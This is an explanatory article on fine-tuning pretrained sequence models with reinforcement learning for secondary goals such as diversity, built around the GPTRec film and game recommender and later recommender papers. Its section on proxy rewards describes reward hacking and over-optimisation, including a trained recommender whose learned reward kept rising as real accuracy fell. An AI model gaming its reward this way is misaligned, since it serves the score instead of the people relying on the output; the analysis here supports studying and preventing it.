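# Fine-tuning pretrained sequence models with reinforcement learning for diversity and other secondary goals, and the risk of over-optimising the reward

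## Pretraining, rewards and why variety needs a second stage

A sequence model generates its output one element at a time, choosing each one based on those before it. The elements can be words, recommended films, notes in a melody, or characters in a string that encodes a molecule. Developers often train such a model in two stages. During supervised pre-training, the model learns to imitate a large set of example sequences. During reinforcement fine-tuning, it generates its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

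The second stage lets developers pursue goals that their training examples do not show. A film service may want its lists to cover several genres or rely less on well-known titles. Aims like these, pursued in addition to accuracy, are called secondary goals. The reward only approximates what the designers want, so enough training on it can raise the score while making the outputs worse.

By around 2016 and 2017, researchers in translation and dialogue had begun to pretrain models and then tune them on rewards. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) did this for melodies and molecules while keeping the model close to its starting point. REINVENT, a molecule generator from the same year, worked similarly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the earliest work on tuning language models to human preferences dates from 2019. OpenAI later used the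 technique to train ChatGPT.

### What next-element training imitates

Pre-training relies on the fact that the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its elements, each given the elements before it.

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

At each position in a real sequence, the model assigns a probability to every possible next element. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the element that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the model's parameters to reduce the total loss across the data set.

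This loss doesn't measure whether a sequence is useful, pleasant or varied. A model that minimises it reproduces the statistics of its data, including unwanted habits. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained language model, continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the 2009 calendar, rather like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences. In music, Jaques and colleagues describe melodies from next-note training as wandering, without a consistent theme, and prone to repeating the same note.

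A recommender learns to predict the next item from the ordered history of what each person watched or bought. Such models usually produce a list by scoring every item separately and taking the top ten. Petrov and Macdonald (2024) point out in *Aligning GPTRec with Beyond-Accuracy Goals with Reinforcement Learning* that similar items tend to get similar scores, so the ten tend to look alike.

Pretraining leaves a model with some variety. If you sample from a language model many times, you get roughly the spread of answers its data contained, but pretraining gives you no way to ask for more variety than that.

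### Why examples alone do not teach variety

Diversity is a property of a whole set of outputs. A space opera may be an excellent suggestion for a given viewer, but a poor one as the fourth space opera in the same list. Similarly, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) notes that one can only assess the diversity of a language model's output by looking at several responses to the same prompt. The next-element loss compares one prediction with one recorded element, so it cannot measure a property of the whole set. Petrov and Macdonald formalise this by writing the goal as R(h, g), where h is a user's history and g is the complete list of recommendations. A loss that treats items one by one cannot optimise R, because R depends on how the items combine.

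This would matter less if there were lists to learn from that were both relevant and varied. A model that builds its list item by item can take account of what it has already placed, so in principle it could learn variety by imitating such lists. But they hardly exist. The logs record what people did next, not the best set of ten films to show them. Finding the best list by brute force is infeasible, because a catalogue of 3,000 films allows about 6 × 10³⁴ ordered lists of ten. Using another recommender to write the examples is circular, since, as Petrov and Macdonald observe, it would have to be at least as good as the one being trained.

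A partial solution is to reorder accurate lists for variety using existing heuristics, then train a model to copy the results. Petrov and Macdonald accept that these heuristics help somewhat, but see no evidence that they produce lists close to the best achievable. A model trained on their output would presumably have the same shortcomings.

Diversity measures also often lack a usable gradient, which almost all neural-network training depends on. A gradient measures how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Suppose a tiny change in the parameters raises a documentary's score from 0.41 to 0.42, while the tenth film on the list has 0.50. The list stays the same, so the diversity measure does too, and its gradient is zero. If the parameters change enough for the documentary to displace the tenth film, the measure jumps, and the jump doesn't provide a usable gradient either.

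Engineers can replace a measure that changes in jumps with a smooth approximation that has a gradient. *Beyond Static Best-of-N* (2026), a paper on recommendation with language models, discusses this for ranking measures and objects that the approximation diverges from the measure people actually use to evaluate the list. This drawback doesn't rule out the approach. The lack of examples looks like the harder problem, because a smooth loss over whole lists doesn't supply example lists for the model to imitate.

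### Learning from scores

Reinforcement fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model, which practitioners call the policy at this stage, meaning a probability distribution over outputs. They usually keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, for comparison. In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt (or a viewing history) and generates one or more complete outputs, and a scoring procedure computes a reward for each. The software then raises the probability of the outputs that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly, and the adjusted policy generates the next batch.

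Nobody has to supply an ideal list here, since the policy produces its own candidates. The scorer can look at a complete list, or at several answers together. The update itself, known as the policy gradient, fits on one line:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is the prompt, y is the output and π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to y. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. The advantage, A, measures how good y was. The update moves the parameters in that direction if A is positive and in the opposite direction if A is negative.

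It may seem odd that this works when the score has no gradient. The reason is a short piece of algebra. The quantity to maximise is the average reward, Σ π(y | x) R(y), summed over all possible outputs. Changing the parameters changes the probabilities, but leaves the score R(y) of any particular output alone. Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π, the gradient of the sum is

Σ π(y | x) · R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

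which is just the average of R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over outputs drawn from the policy. The software can estimate that average by sampling. It needs the value of the reward and never its slope.

The estimate is noisy, however, because it uses few samples. *Beyond Static Best-of-N* describes direct reinforcement learning as notoriously unstable in practice and sensitive to how the reward is scaled. A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, so that A measures how much better an output did than expected. Lambert explains that a suitable baseline reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update. PPO, the algorithm used for the film and game recommender in the next section, trains an extra network to predict the baseline.

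*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper option called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy answers the same question several times, and the group provides its own baseline:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy answers an arithmetic question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If two of the four had been right, each correct answer would have had an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. So a rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. If all four answers score the same, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group.

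Groups are larger in practice. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, sampled 64 answers per question. Some researchers criticise the division by the standard deviation, and Lambert notes that it gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The group also helps with variety, because it already contains the several responses to one prompt that a diversity score needs. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* uses GRPO in this way, with a reward that covers genre, style, tone and the names in the stories.

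### How far the policy has moved

Every update takes the policy further from the reference model, and developers want a number for the distance. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy P and a reference model Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

For example, if a recommender can suggest only a comedy or a thriller, the reference model might give each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy might give the comedy 0.9 and the thriller 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is then 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

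KL divergence is not strictly a distance, because swapping P and Q changes the result (here to 0.511). With the policy as P, as above, the divergence grows quickly when the policy gives a high probability to something that was unlikely under the reference model. If the reference model had given the comedy a probability of only 0.01 and the policy raised it to 0.5, the divergence would be 1.61 nats.

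Summing over every possible paragraph or melody is infeasible, so the software samples outputs from the policy and averages the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Many training runs then subtract a multiple of this estimate from the reward to discourage the policy from drifting too far.

### Where the reward comes from

Some rewards are exact formulas. Petrov and Macdonald assume the target is already known and measurable, and combine a ranking-accuracy score with a measure of diversity or popularity. They need no human labellers because a computer can calculate the score of any list.

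Other goals, such as explaining opportunity cost clearly, are hard to express as a formula. For these, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. The reward model then gives any new output a single score. Developers can use this score to train for qualities that nobody can define precisely, but it is a prediction and can be wrong.

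The remaining kind of reward is based on correctness. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. These kinds of reward can overlap. In *DeepSeekMath*, the reward came from a learned model trained on labels that were produced by checking whether answers were correct.

*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of reward can matter. The team trained a small language model to recommend industrial and scientific products from Amazon, using different rewards in turn. They measured accuracy with NDCG@10, which gives more credit the nearer the right item is to the top of a list of ten. With a reward that only checked for the right product, the model scored 0.122. Adding a larger penalty for mistakes the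 model was more likely to make raised this to 0.126. The team also tried rewards from two other trained models. One scored similarity in meaning to the right product, and the other was a conventional recommender. With these rewards, accuracy was only 0.039 and 0.041 respectively, and during training both rewards kept rising even as accuracy fell.

The comparison somewhat favoured the reward that checks for the right product, since that check is very close to what NDCG measures. Still, the rising scores show that the policy was getting better at what the training rewarded, even though that no longer meant recommending well.

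A proxy reward is the score that training optimises, which can differ from the purpose behind it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. This applies even to exact formulas. A diversity formula may compute the average difference between films perfectly, but a list of ten unrelated films that the viewer would hate could still score very well. Reward hacking is when a policy earns a high score in a way that does not serve the purpose. Over-optimisation is training past the point where further gains in the proxy come with losses in real quality.

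Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may score just as well on new prompts. Testing it on new data with the same reward can therefore miss the problem, so evaluators need another way to judge the outputs.

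## The two-stage procedure, worked through on a film and game recommender

Petrov and Macdonald trained GPTRec to recommend films and computer games. It uses the same kind of neural network as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but its sequences consist of films or games instead of words. In the first stage, it learns only from which items people chose and in what order. The reward adds information about genres in the second stage.

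### Scoring items separately or one after another

Recommenders usually score every item separately and return the K items with the highest scores, which Petrov and Macdonald (2023) call the Top-K strategy in *Generative Sequential Recommendation with GPTRec*. They give the example of someone who has just bought a coffee machine. Coffee beans are a sensible suggestion, but every brand of beans gets a high score, so beans can fill the whole list when one or two bags would do. This happens because the score of the second bag can't depend on whether the first is already on the list.

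Petrov (2025), in *Effective and Efficient Transformer Models for Sequential Recommendation*, gives a geometric reason why such lists look alike. These models usually turn the person's history and each item into vectors, then score each item by how closely its vector matches the history's. The top ten items therefore lie near one point, or in one direction, in the vector space. Petrov imagines a viewer who likes horror, westerns or documentaries depending on their mood, and plots the film vectors of SASRec, a well-known recommender, in two dimensions. No location on the plot is close to all three genres. The plot illustrates the difficulty but can't prove that no such point exists, because the original vectors have many more dimensions.

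Under the Next-K strategy, the model chooses one item, adds it to its own input, and scores the whole catalogue again before choosing the next. Each score depends on the history, the candidate item and the list so far, so after placing one bag of coffee beans, the model can give the other bags a lower score. A list of K items takes K passes through the network instead of one. Petrov and Macdonald report about 300 milliseconds per list on their hardware, which they consider fast enough for many uses.

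### Stage one: copying a teacher's lists

Good example lists hardly exist, so Petrov and Macdonald use the first stage only to teach GPTRec to produce a sensible list one item at a time. They train an ordinary Top-K recommender, the teacher, on the logs and use it to generate a list for every history in the training set. GPTRec then learns to reproduce these lists with the usual next-element loss. Its input contains the history, a separator and the items already in the list, so it can distinguish what the person chose from what it has recommended.

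The first teacher was a Markov chain, a simple model that counts how often one item appears somewhere after another and turns the counts into probabilities. To score a candidate, it adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over the person's history, with a weight of 0.6 for the latest item, 0.36 for the one before, and so on. It takes a few seconds to train. On the film data, GPTRec with this teacher reached an NDCG@10 of 0.1638, about the same as the 0.1617 of BERT4Rec, a strong Top-K recommender. On the game data it reached only 0.0546 against BERT4Rec's 0.0923, so Petrov and Macdonald used BERT4Rec as the teacher instead, and GPTRec then reached 0.0908.

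One could skip this stage and run an existing recommender as Next-K, appending each recommendation to the end of the history. Petrov measured the resulting loss of accuracy. The table gives the change in NDCG@10 when the same trained model switches from Top-K to Next-K.

| Model | Films | Games |
|---|---|---|
| SASRec | −33.7% | −16.4% |
| BERT4Rec | −19.2% | −20.4% |
| GPTRec's network, trained on logs in the ordinary way | −26.0% | −18.1% |
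| GPTRec, trained on a teacher's lists | −3.9% | 0.0% |

The last two rows share a network design, so the difference between them must come from the training. Petrov attributes it to accumulating errors. Recommenders of this kind give most weight to the last items in their input. When a model appends its own suggestion there, it treats the suggestion as something the person has just watched, so a poor second suggestion makes the third and fourth worse too.

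GPTRec seems to learn popularity bias from its teacher, along with the ability to recommend. Petrov and Macdonald measure this bias as the average popularity of the recommended items, divided by the same average for a system that recommends the most popular items to everyone, so the maximum is 1. On games, GPTRec scored 0.8790 with the Markov chain as teacher and 0.5041 with BERT4Rec. On films, with the Markov chain as teacher, it scored 0.4470, against 0.3222 for BERT4Rec itself, so it started the second stage with more popularity bias than the recommender it would later be compared with.

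### Splitting a list's score between positions

Stage two trains the model on a score for the whole list, R = NDCG + λ · (secondary goal), where λ sets how much the secondary goal counts. GPTRec chooses ten items from the catalogue, one at a time. Some earlier reinforcement-learning recommenders chose the complete list in a single decision, which leaves far too many options to compare.

If the score only exists for complete lists, the first nine choices earn nothing and the tenth earns everything. This is valid, but it makes learning harder, because the software has to work out which of the ten choices deserved the credit. Petrov and Macdonald avoid the problem by splitting each measure into parts that the software can calculate as the list grows. When training for diversity, the item in position i earns

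rᵢ = yᵢ / log₂(i + 1) + λ · (1 / (K(K − 1))) · Σ_{j<i} distance(gᵢ, gⱼ)

yᵢ is 1 if the item is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and gᵢ is the item. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but base 2 is the convention and makes a correct first item worth exactly 1. The distance is the cosine distance between the two items' genre vectors, which is 0 if their genres are identical and 1 if they have none in common. The second part, summed over all positions, gives the intra-list distance (ILD).

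For a list of three films, K(K − 1) is 6. The first film receives no diversity reward because no film comes before it. The second is at a distance of 0.5 from the first, so it receives 0.5/6 = 0.083. The third has no genre in common with either, so its distance from each is 1 and it receives (1 + 1)/6 = 0.333. The list's ILD is therefore 0.417. If the second film is also the one the person watched next, it receives a further 1/log₂(3) = 0.631 for accuracy.

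To reduce popularity bias, the second part of the formula becomes −λ times the item's frequency in the training data, so each popular title lowers the policy's reward as soon as it appears.

### Stage two: proximal policy optimisation

The algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains two networks together, the policy and the value model. Both start from the finished stage-one model's weights, but the value model has a new final layer that outputs a single number. That number predicts how much reward the remaining positions will bring, given a history and a partial list.

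In each round, the software takes a batch of histories and the policy generates a list for each. It draws items at random according to their probabilities, although at test time it always takes the most probable one. Without this randomness it would never try anything new. The software then computes the reward at each position and compares it with the value model's prediction:

δᵢ = (reward for the new item) + γ · (predicted reward after adding it) − (predicted reward before adding it)

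The discount γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and the value model predicts 0.40 for the rest of a list. The policy adds a western that earns 0.08, and the prediction for the remaining positions falls to 0.35. Then δ = 0.08 + 0.35 − 0.40 = 0.03, so the western did slightly better than expected.

The advantage of a choice is its own δ plus the δs of the choices after it, with weights that shrink at each step, so an early item can receive some credit for what it makes possible later. A first film that leaves room for a varied list may get a positive advantage even though its own diversity reward is zero.

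The software then makes several updates using the same lists. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that generated them, so PPO tracks the ratio between the new and old probability of each item. It maximises

min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and clip forces the ratio to stay within the given range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the western had a probability of 0.10 when the policy chose it. With a positive advantage, the updates raise that probability. Once it passes 0.12, the clipped term takes over and this example stops pushing it upward. With a negative advantage, the downward push stops at 0.08. According to Petrov and Macdonald, the ratio moves away from 1 very quickly without clipping.

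Clipping compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so it doesn't limit the total distance from the stage-one model. Ten successive increases of 20%, for example, multiply a probability by more than six. Many language-model runs add a KL penalty to limit this distance, but GPTRec's printed loss has none. It also lacks the original PPO paper's entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over more items. Petrov and Macdonald tried the bonus and saw no improvement in overall quality. Only the accuracy part of the reward discourages the policy from losing what it learned in stage one.

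Running these steps strictly in turn was too slow. Generating lists item by item left the graphics processor mostly idle, and training one model could take up to a week. Petrov and Macdonald split the work into three kinds of process that run at the same time:

- Generators run on ordinary processors. They load the latest policy, produce lists and save them in a cache that holds the most recent batches.
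- The optimiser runs on the graphics processor. It draws batches from the cache and updates both networks.
- The validator repeatedly tests the latest policy on held-out data, and its results determine which version the researchers keep.

The optimiser often works with lists from a slightly outdated policy, which PPO's ratio can handle. The new arrangement cut training to a few hours.

### What the extra variety cost

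The film dataset, MovieLens-1M, contains about a million ratings of 3,416 films in 18 genres by 6,040 people. The median person rated 96 films. The game dataset, Steam-2M, contains 2.2 million interactions by 201,963 people, but covers only the 1,000 most popular games on the Steam store. The median history has seven games. For each person, the researchers hid the latest item and tested whether the model recommended it.

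Training on accuracy alone made little difference. NDCG@10 rose from 0.1638 to 0.1682 on films and from 0.0908 to 0.0912 on games, and neither change was statistically significant. Petrov and Macdonald conclude that the first stage is enough for anyone who only wants accuracy. The diversity reward had a much larger effect. In the table, Recall@1 is the share of people whose hidden item came first on the list, and Recall@10 is the share whose hidden item appeared anywhere on it.

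| Training reward | NDCG@10 | Recall@1 | Recall@10 | ILD | Popularity bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, accuracy only | 0.1682 | 0.0829 | 0.2785 | 0.2878 | 0.4205 |
| Films, λ = 0.2 | 0.1499 | 0.0798 | 0.2298 | 0.3621 | 0.5212 |
| Films, λ = 1.0 | 0.1272 | 0.0795 | 0.1748 | 0.4349 | 0.5016 |
| Games, accuracy only | 0.0912 | 0.0328 | 0.1709 | 0.3148 | 0.5029 |
| Games, λ = 1.0 | 0.0837 | 0.0325 | 0.1530 | 0.3636 | 0.4825 |
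| Games, λ = 3.0 | 0.0699 | 0.0303 | 0.1174 | 0.4205 | 0.4744 |

(For the last row, the text of the paper gives λ as 6.0, and Petrov's thesis repeats this. The results table gives 3.0, which is probably right, since both works also report that λ for diversity went no higher than 3.)

On films, the first step lowered NDCG by 0.0183 and raised ILD by 0.0743, a loss of 0.246 NDCG per unit of ILD gained. The second step lowered NDCG by 0.0227 and raised ILD by 0.0728, a loss of 0.312 per unit, which is about 27% more than in the first step. On games, the loss per unit rose from 0.154 to 0.243.

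The NDCG lost per unit of ILD gained can be compared directly with λ, which is the amount of NDCG that counts as much as one unit of ILD in the reward. At λ = 0.2, more variety raises the reward only if it loses less than 0.2 NDCG per unit of ILD, and on films the loss was 0.246. The λ = 0.2 model therefore scored slightly lower on the test data than the accuracy-only model by the formula it was trained to maximise, with 0.222 against 0.226. This may be noise, or less NDCG may have been lost per unit of ILD on the training histories. The choice of version could also have contributed, because the validator tested on only 128 people, of whom about 36 would have a hit at the accuracy-only model's rate.

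Nearly all of the loss came from lower down the list. On films, Recall@10 fell by 37% between the accuracy-only model and λ = 1.0, while Recall@1 fell by 4% and stayed above BERT4Rec's 0.0608. The reward formula explains the difference. A correct first item earns 1, and the accuracy-only model gets it right about 8% of the time, so the expected accuracy reward in first place is about 0.08. The first position has no diversity reward. A correct tenth item earns 0.29, and positions two to ten each contain the hidden item about 2% of the time, so the expected accuracy reward in tenth place is roughly 0.006. With λ = 1.0, the tenth item can earn up to 0.1 for differing from the other nine. The reward therefore favoured keeping the best guess at the top and using the rest of the list for variety.

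An ILD of 0.4349 is close to the printed formula's maximum of 0.5. Ten films form 45 pairs, but the formula divides the sum of their distances by 10 × 9 = 90, so the score is half the average distance. No distance exceeds 1, so the score can't exceed 0.5. A score of 0.4349 means an average distance of 0.87, compared with 0.58 for the accuracy-only model. If every film had exactly two genres, a pair with one genre in common would have a distance of 0.5, and a list with this score would have about 12 such pairs and 33 pairs with nothing in common. Nobody asked viewers which model's lists they preferred, and a list whose films share almost no genres could easily be more varied than most people want.

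Popularity bias also went up on films as the lists became more diverse, from 0.4205 to 0.5212, and was still 0.5016 at λ = 1.0. The reward for these runs didn't include popularity. The ten most popular films form a more varied list (ILD 0.3222) than BERT4Rec's recommendations (0.2746), so recommending well-known titles from different genres may be an easy way to gain diversity while keeping some chance of a hit. But the most popular games are also more varied than BERT4Rec's lists, and popularity bias fell slightly on games, so this can't be the whole explanation.

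The two goals also conflicted in the other direction, as reducing popularity bias lowered diversity. When Petrov and Macdonald trained the film model to reduce popularity bias, λ = 3.0 brought it down to 0.3936 with almost no loss of accuracy (NDCG@10 was 0.1669), but ILD fell to 0.2774. At λ = 6.0, the bias fell to 0.1742, NDCG@10 to 0.1392 and ILD to 0.2648. A developer who cares about both goals would need to include both in the reward, or at least measure the one left out.

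### Was reinforcement learning better than reordering?

A much simpler way to get variety is to reorder the recommender's results without changing the recommender itself. Maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, does this greedily. It takes the highest-scoring item first, then fills each later position with the item that best balances a high score against low similarity to those already chosen. MMR can therefore respond to earlier choices even though the underlying model can't. However, it doesn't account for how a choice affects later positions, while the advantages in PPO can reward a policy for choices that improve results further down the list. Companies commonly add steps like this. *LIGE-GR* (2026), a paper on industrial recommendation, describes the usual system as one that scores items individually, with an additional layer to enforce diversity.

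Petrov and Macdonald re-ranked BERT4Rec's results with MMR to increase diversity, and with a similar greedy method to reduce popularity bias. They varied the weight of the secondary goal in each and compared the resulting trade-offs with GPTRec's. GPTRec did better in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, popularity bias on games, they could not distinguish the two methods statistically. At the same level of diversity on games, GPTRec's NDCG@10 was about 10% higher than that of BERT4Rec with MMR.

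In the popularity-bias experiment on films, GPTRec has an NDCG@10 of 0.1392 and a bias of 0.1742, while BERT4Rec's reordered lists have an NDCG@10 of 0.1267 and a bias of 0.1893. This is an improvement over BERT4Rec with reordering, although the paper's abstract presents it as an improvement over BERT4Rec. Plain BERT4Rec is more accurate than both, with an NDCG@10 of 0.1617.

The experiment doesn't establish how much of the advantage came from reinforcement learning, because the systems compared started from different models. Applying MMR to GPTRec's own stage-one scores would have isolated the effect, but the paper doesn't report this test. The baselines were also fairly basic. Petrov explains that the aim was to show that one method could serve different goals, not to beat the best specialised method for each. Petrov tried to include SMORL, an earlier recommender that used reinforcement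 learning for diversity, but its code wasn't public and its paper omitted important training details.

Both catalogues are tiny by commercial standards. Petrov and Macdonald showed in 2023 that GPTRec could represent each item by several shorter codes, which shrank its table of item vectors by 40% while matching SASRec's accuracy. They did not use these codes in the reinforcement-learning experiments.

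The offline test is a more serious limitation. It counts only the next item in each person's log as correct. If a varied list contains a documentary that the person would have loved but never came across, the test records a miss. The test may therefore overstate how much variety harms the recommendations. It could also understate the harm if people find a list of ten unrelated films confusing. A study with real users could settle this, but Petrov and Macdonald didn't run one.

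### What recommenders changed in 2025 and 2026

The two-stage procedure has since become common in recommenders built on language models. *Towards Sample-Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Recommendation* (2026) explains that a model without supervised training would hardly ever recommend a right item from a large catalogue, so it would get almost no positive rewards to learn from. The paper also calls GRPO the default algorithm for the second stage.

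*Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) describes Rank-GRPO, a method for conversational recommenders that assigns credit to individual ranks instead of the whole output. This approach resembles GPTRec's reward per position.

The source of the reward has changed more. GPTRec's reward was a known formula, whereas many commercial systems now take theirs from their existing production ranking model. Xu, Yao and Zou (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, warn that these rankers were trained on logs of items that the system chose to show, so their scores are unreliable for some recommendations. They propose training on real examples throughout and applying the reward only where it seems to separate good candidates from bad.

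OneReason, a recommender from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, has a reward that treats diversity quite differently from GPTRec's. The model first writes a passage of reasoning about a person's interests and then recommends items, each represented by three codes. The first code roughly indicates the category. During training, the model writes several passages for each person and generates K items from each passage. According to the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), each item earns

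reward = hit · (m − 1) / (K − 1)

where hit is 1 if the item is among those the person really went on to choose, and m is the number of different first codes among the K items from the same passage. Suppose a passage leads to eight items with five different first codes. A correct item then earns 4/7 = 0.57. If all eight items have the same first code, even a correct one earns nothing.

Because OneReason multiplies the two parts of its reward, a varied set without a hit earns nothing. GPTRec's reward adds them, so at λ = 1.0 a list of ten completely unrelated films that nobody wants would earn 0.5, more than the 0.456 that the accuracy-only model's lists earn on average by the same formula. However, a set of items that all share a first code earns nothing under OneReason's reward, even if every item is a hit and the person really has just one interest. Correct items earn a reward only if the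 same passage also leads to items with other first codes, and wrong items earn nothing even in a varied set. The incentive for variety must therefore work mainly through the reasoning passage, which all K items share.

OneReason compares versions trained with and without the diversity factor on recommending live streams. The factor improved recall, with larger gains for the top 32 items than for the top one. In GPTRec, more diversity came with lower recall. Differences in testing may partly explain the contrasting results, because OneReason can count hits on several items per person, which gives a varied list more chances to be right.

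The *OneReason Technical Report* notes that, even with the diversity factor, reinforcement learning still concentrates the model's output on a small set of high-confidence items. The team used a tighter clipping range for item codes than for reasoning text, because using the same range for both could change the item probabilities too much. They also tried a further round of supervised training on successful outputs from versions of the model specialised in video, shopping, advertising and live streams. The resulting model's first recommendation was sometimes slightly worse than that of a model trained by reinforcement learning on all four together, but its longer lists contained more of the items that people went on to choose.

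## Measuring diversity before rewarding it

Before adding diversity to a reward, developers have to decide what should vary and across which set of outputs. The first choice matters because a measure of diversity in meaning can miss a difference in stylistic diversity. *emb-diversity* (2026), a paper on a software tool for measuring diversity, compares essays by people with essays by language models on the same topics. The average distance in meaning between two essays was nearly the same for people (0.825) and models (0.824), but the average distance in writing style was 0.348 for people and only 0.089 for models.

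Even for a single feature, "more diverse" can mean several things. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items fill them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Nine comedies and one western have as much variety as five of each, but less balance. Replacing the westerns with romantic comedies would reduce the disparity.

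### Within one list

The usual measure for a recommendation list is the intra-list distance, the average distance between its items:

ILD = (sum of d(i, j) over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

GPTRec's ILD scores are half of this value.

*A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) shows that maximising intra-list distance (ILD), the average distance between pairs of items, can fill a list with near-duplicates from two extremes. Suppose films lie on a line from 0 (very light) to 1 (very dark), and a list has room for four. Films at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 have an ILD of 0.56. Two films at 0 and two at 1 have a higher ILD, 0.67, because four of the six pairs are as far apart as possible, even though the list includes nothing in between. In the paper's experiments on film and shopping data, maximising ILD often selected similar or even identical items.

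Ohsaka and Togashi compare ILD with dispersion, the smallest distance between any two items. Dispersion is 0.33 for the evenly spaced films and 0 for the duplicates. But a list of ten films with one repeat scores 0, the same as ten copies of one film. They conclude that dispersion is often suitable for improving a list's diversity but not necessarily for measuring it, and that ILD is suitable for neither. They propose a compromise, Gaussian ILD, which has a setting that moves it gradually between ILD and dispersion.

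How badly ILD fails depends on the distance used. With GPTRec's genre distance, which can't exceed 1, ten mutually unrelated films would score higher than two unrelated groups of five. The ten films would have an average distance of 1, while the two groups would average 25/45 = 0.56 if the films within each group had identical genres.

### Across users

Varied lists don't guarantee variety across a service. Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 films and 100 users all receive the same ten, each from a different genre. Every list has the maximum intra-list diversity (ILD) by genre, but the service recommends only ten films. Now suppose each user receives ten films from their favourite genre, and no film goes to two people. Every list has an ILD of 0, yet the service recommends the entire catalogue.

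Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, use three measures of variety across users. The simplest is the number of different items that appear first on somebody's list. The other two start from an item's exposure, e(i), which is the number of users whose list contains it. Coverage is the share of the catalogue with an exposure above zero. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the exposures are:

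G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |e(i) − e(j)| / (2n² · ē)

Here n is the number of items in the catalogue and ē is their average exposure. If four films have exposures of 7, 1, 1 and 1, the differences sum to 36 and G = 36 / (2 · 16 · 2.5) = 0.45. Equal exposures would give 0. In the example with 100 users, the identical lists have a Gini coefficient of 0.99 and the single-genre lists have 0.

A recommender can easily inflate coverage by showing each obscure film to one person. The four films above have full coverage, although seven of the ten recommendations are for the same film. The Gini coefficient would show this concentration, but random recommendations also score well on it because they spread exposure evenly, so it needs to be used with an accuracy measure. The number of different items ranked first can rise while the other nine places stay the same for everyone.

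These measures can disagree. Li, Dong and colleagues trained a recommender on sports products with a reward for finding the right item and ranking it well. The number of different items ranked first fell from 840 to 788, but coverage across the full lists rose from 26.9% to 30.4%, and recommendations were spread slightly more evenly, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.960 to 0.955.

Another way to measure diversity is to compare what people end up buying. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) examines feedback loops between recommenders and their users. On Amazon data, three of the recommenders more than doubled the average similarity between users as adoption went from none to full, and strongly increased the Gini coefficient across all users. On data from the music service Last.fm, the largest increase in similarity was moderate, and one recommender, ItemKNN, slightly reduced it.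 Convergence therefore depends on both the recommender and the data.

### Different phrases

For a language model, the set is usually several answers to one prompt. The cheapest measure counts phrases:

Distinct-n = (different n-word phrases) / (all n-word phrases)

"A small brown dog" and "a small brown cat" contain six two-word phrases, of which four are different, so Distinct-2 is 4/6, or 0.67. Self-BLEU measures how much each answer's phrases overlap with those of the other answers, so a lower score means more variety, unlike with Distinct-2.

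Distinct-n falls as the amount of text grows, because common phrases recur. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) avoids it for this reason, since the paper compares 50 model answers per prompt with about three human ones. It averages the overlap between pairs of answers instead. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gives a correction that divides the number of different phrases by the number expected from random draws:

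V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᴺ)

N is the number of phrases in the text and V is the number of possible phrases. With V = 10 and N = 20, the expected number of different phrases is 8.78. A text with 8 different phrases scores 0.40 without the correction and 0.91 with it.

The correction doesn't prevent nonsense from scoring as diverse. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, took sets of four sentences from a language model and shuffled the words in each sentence. Distinct-4 rose from 93.0% to 99.9%.

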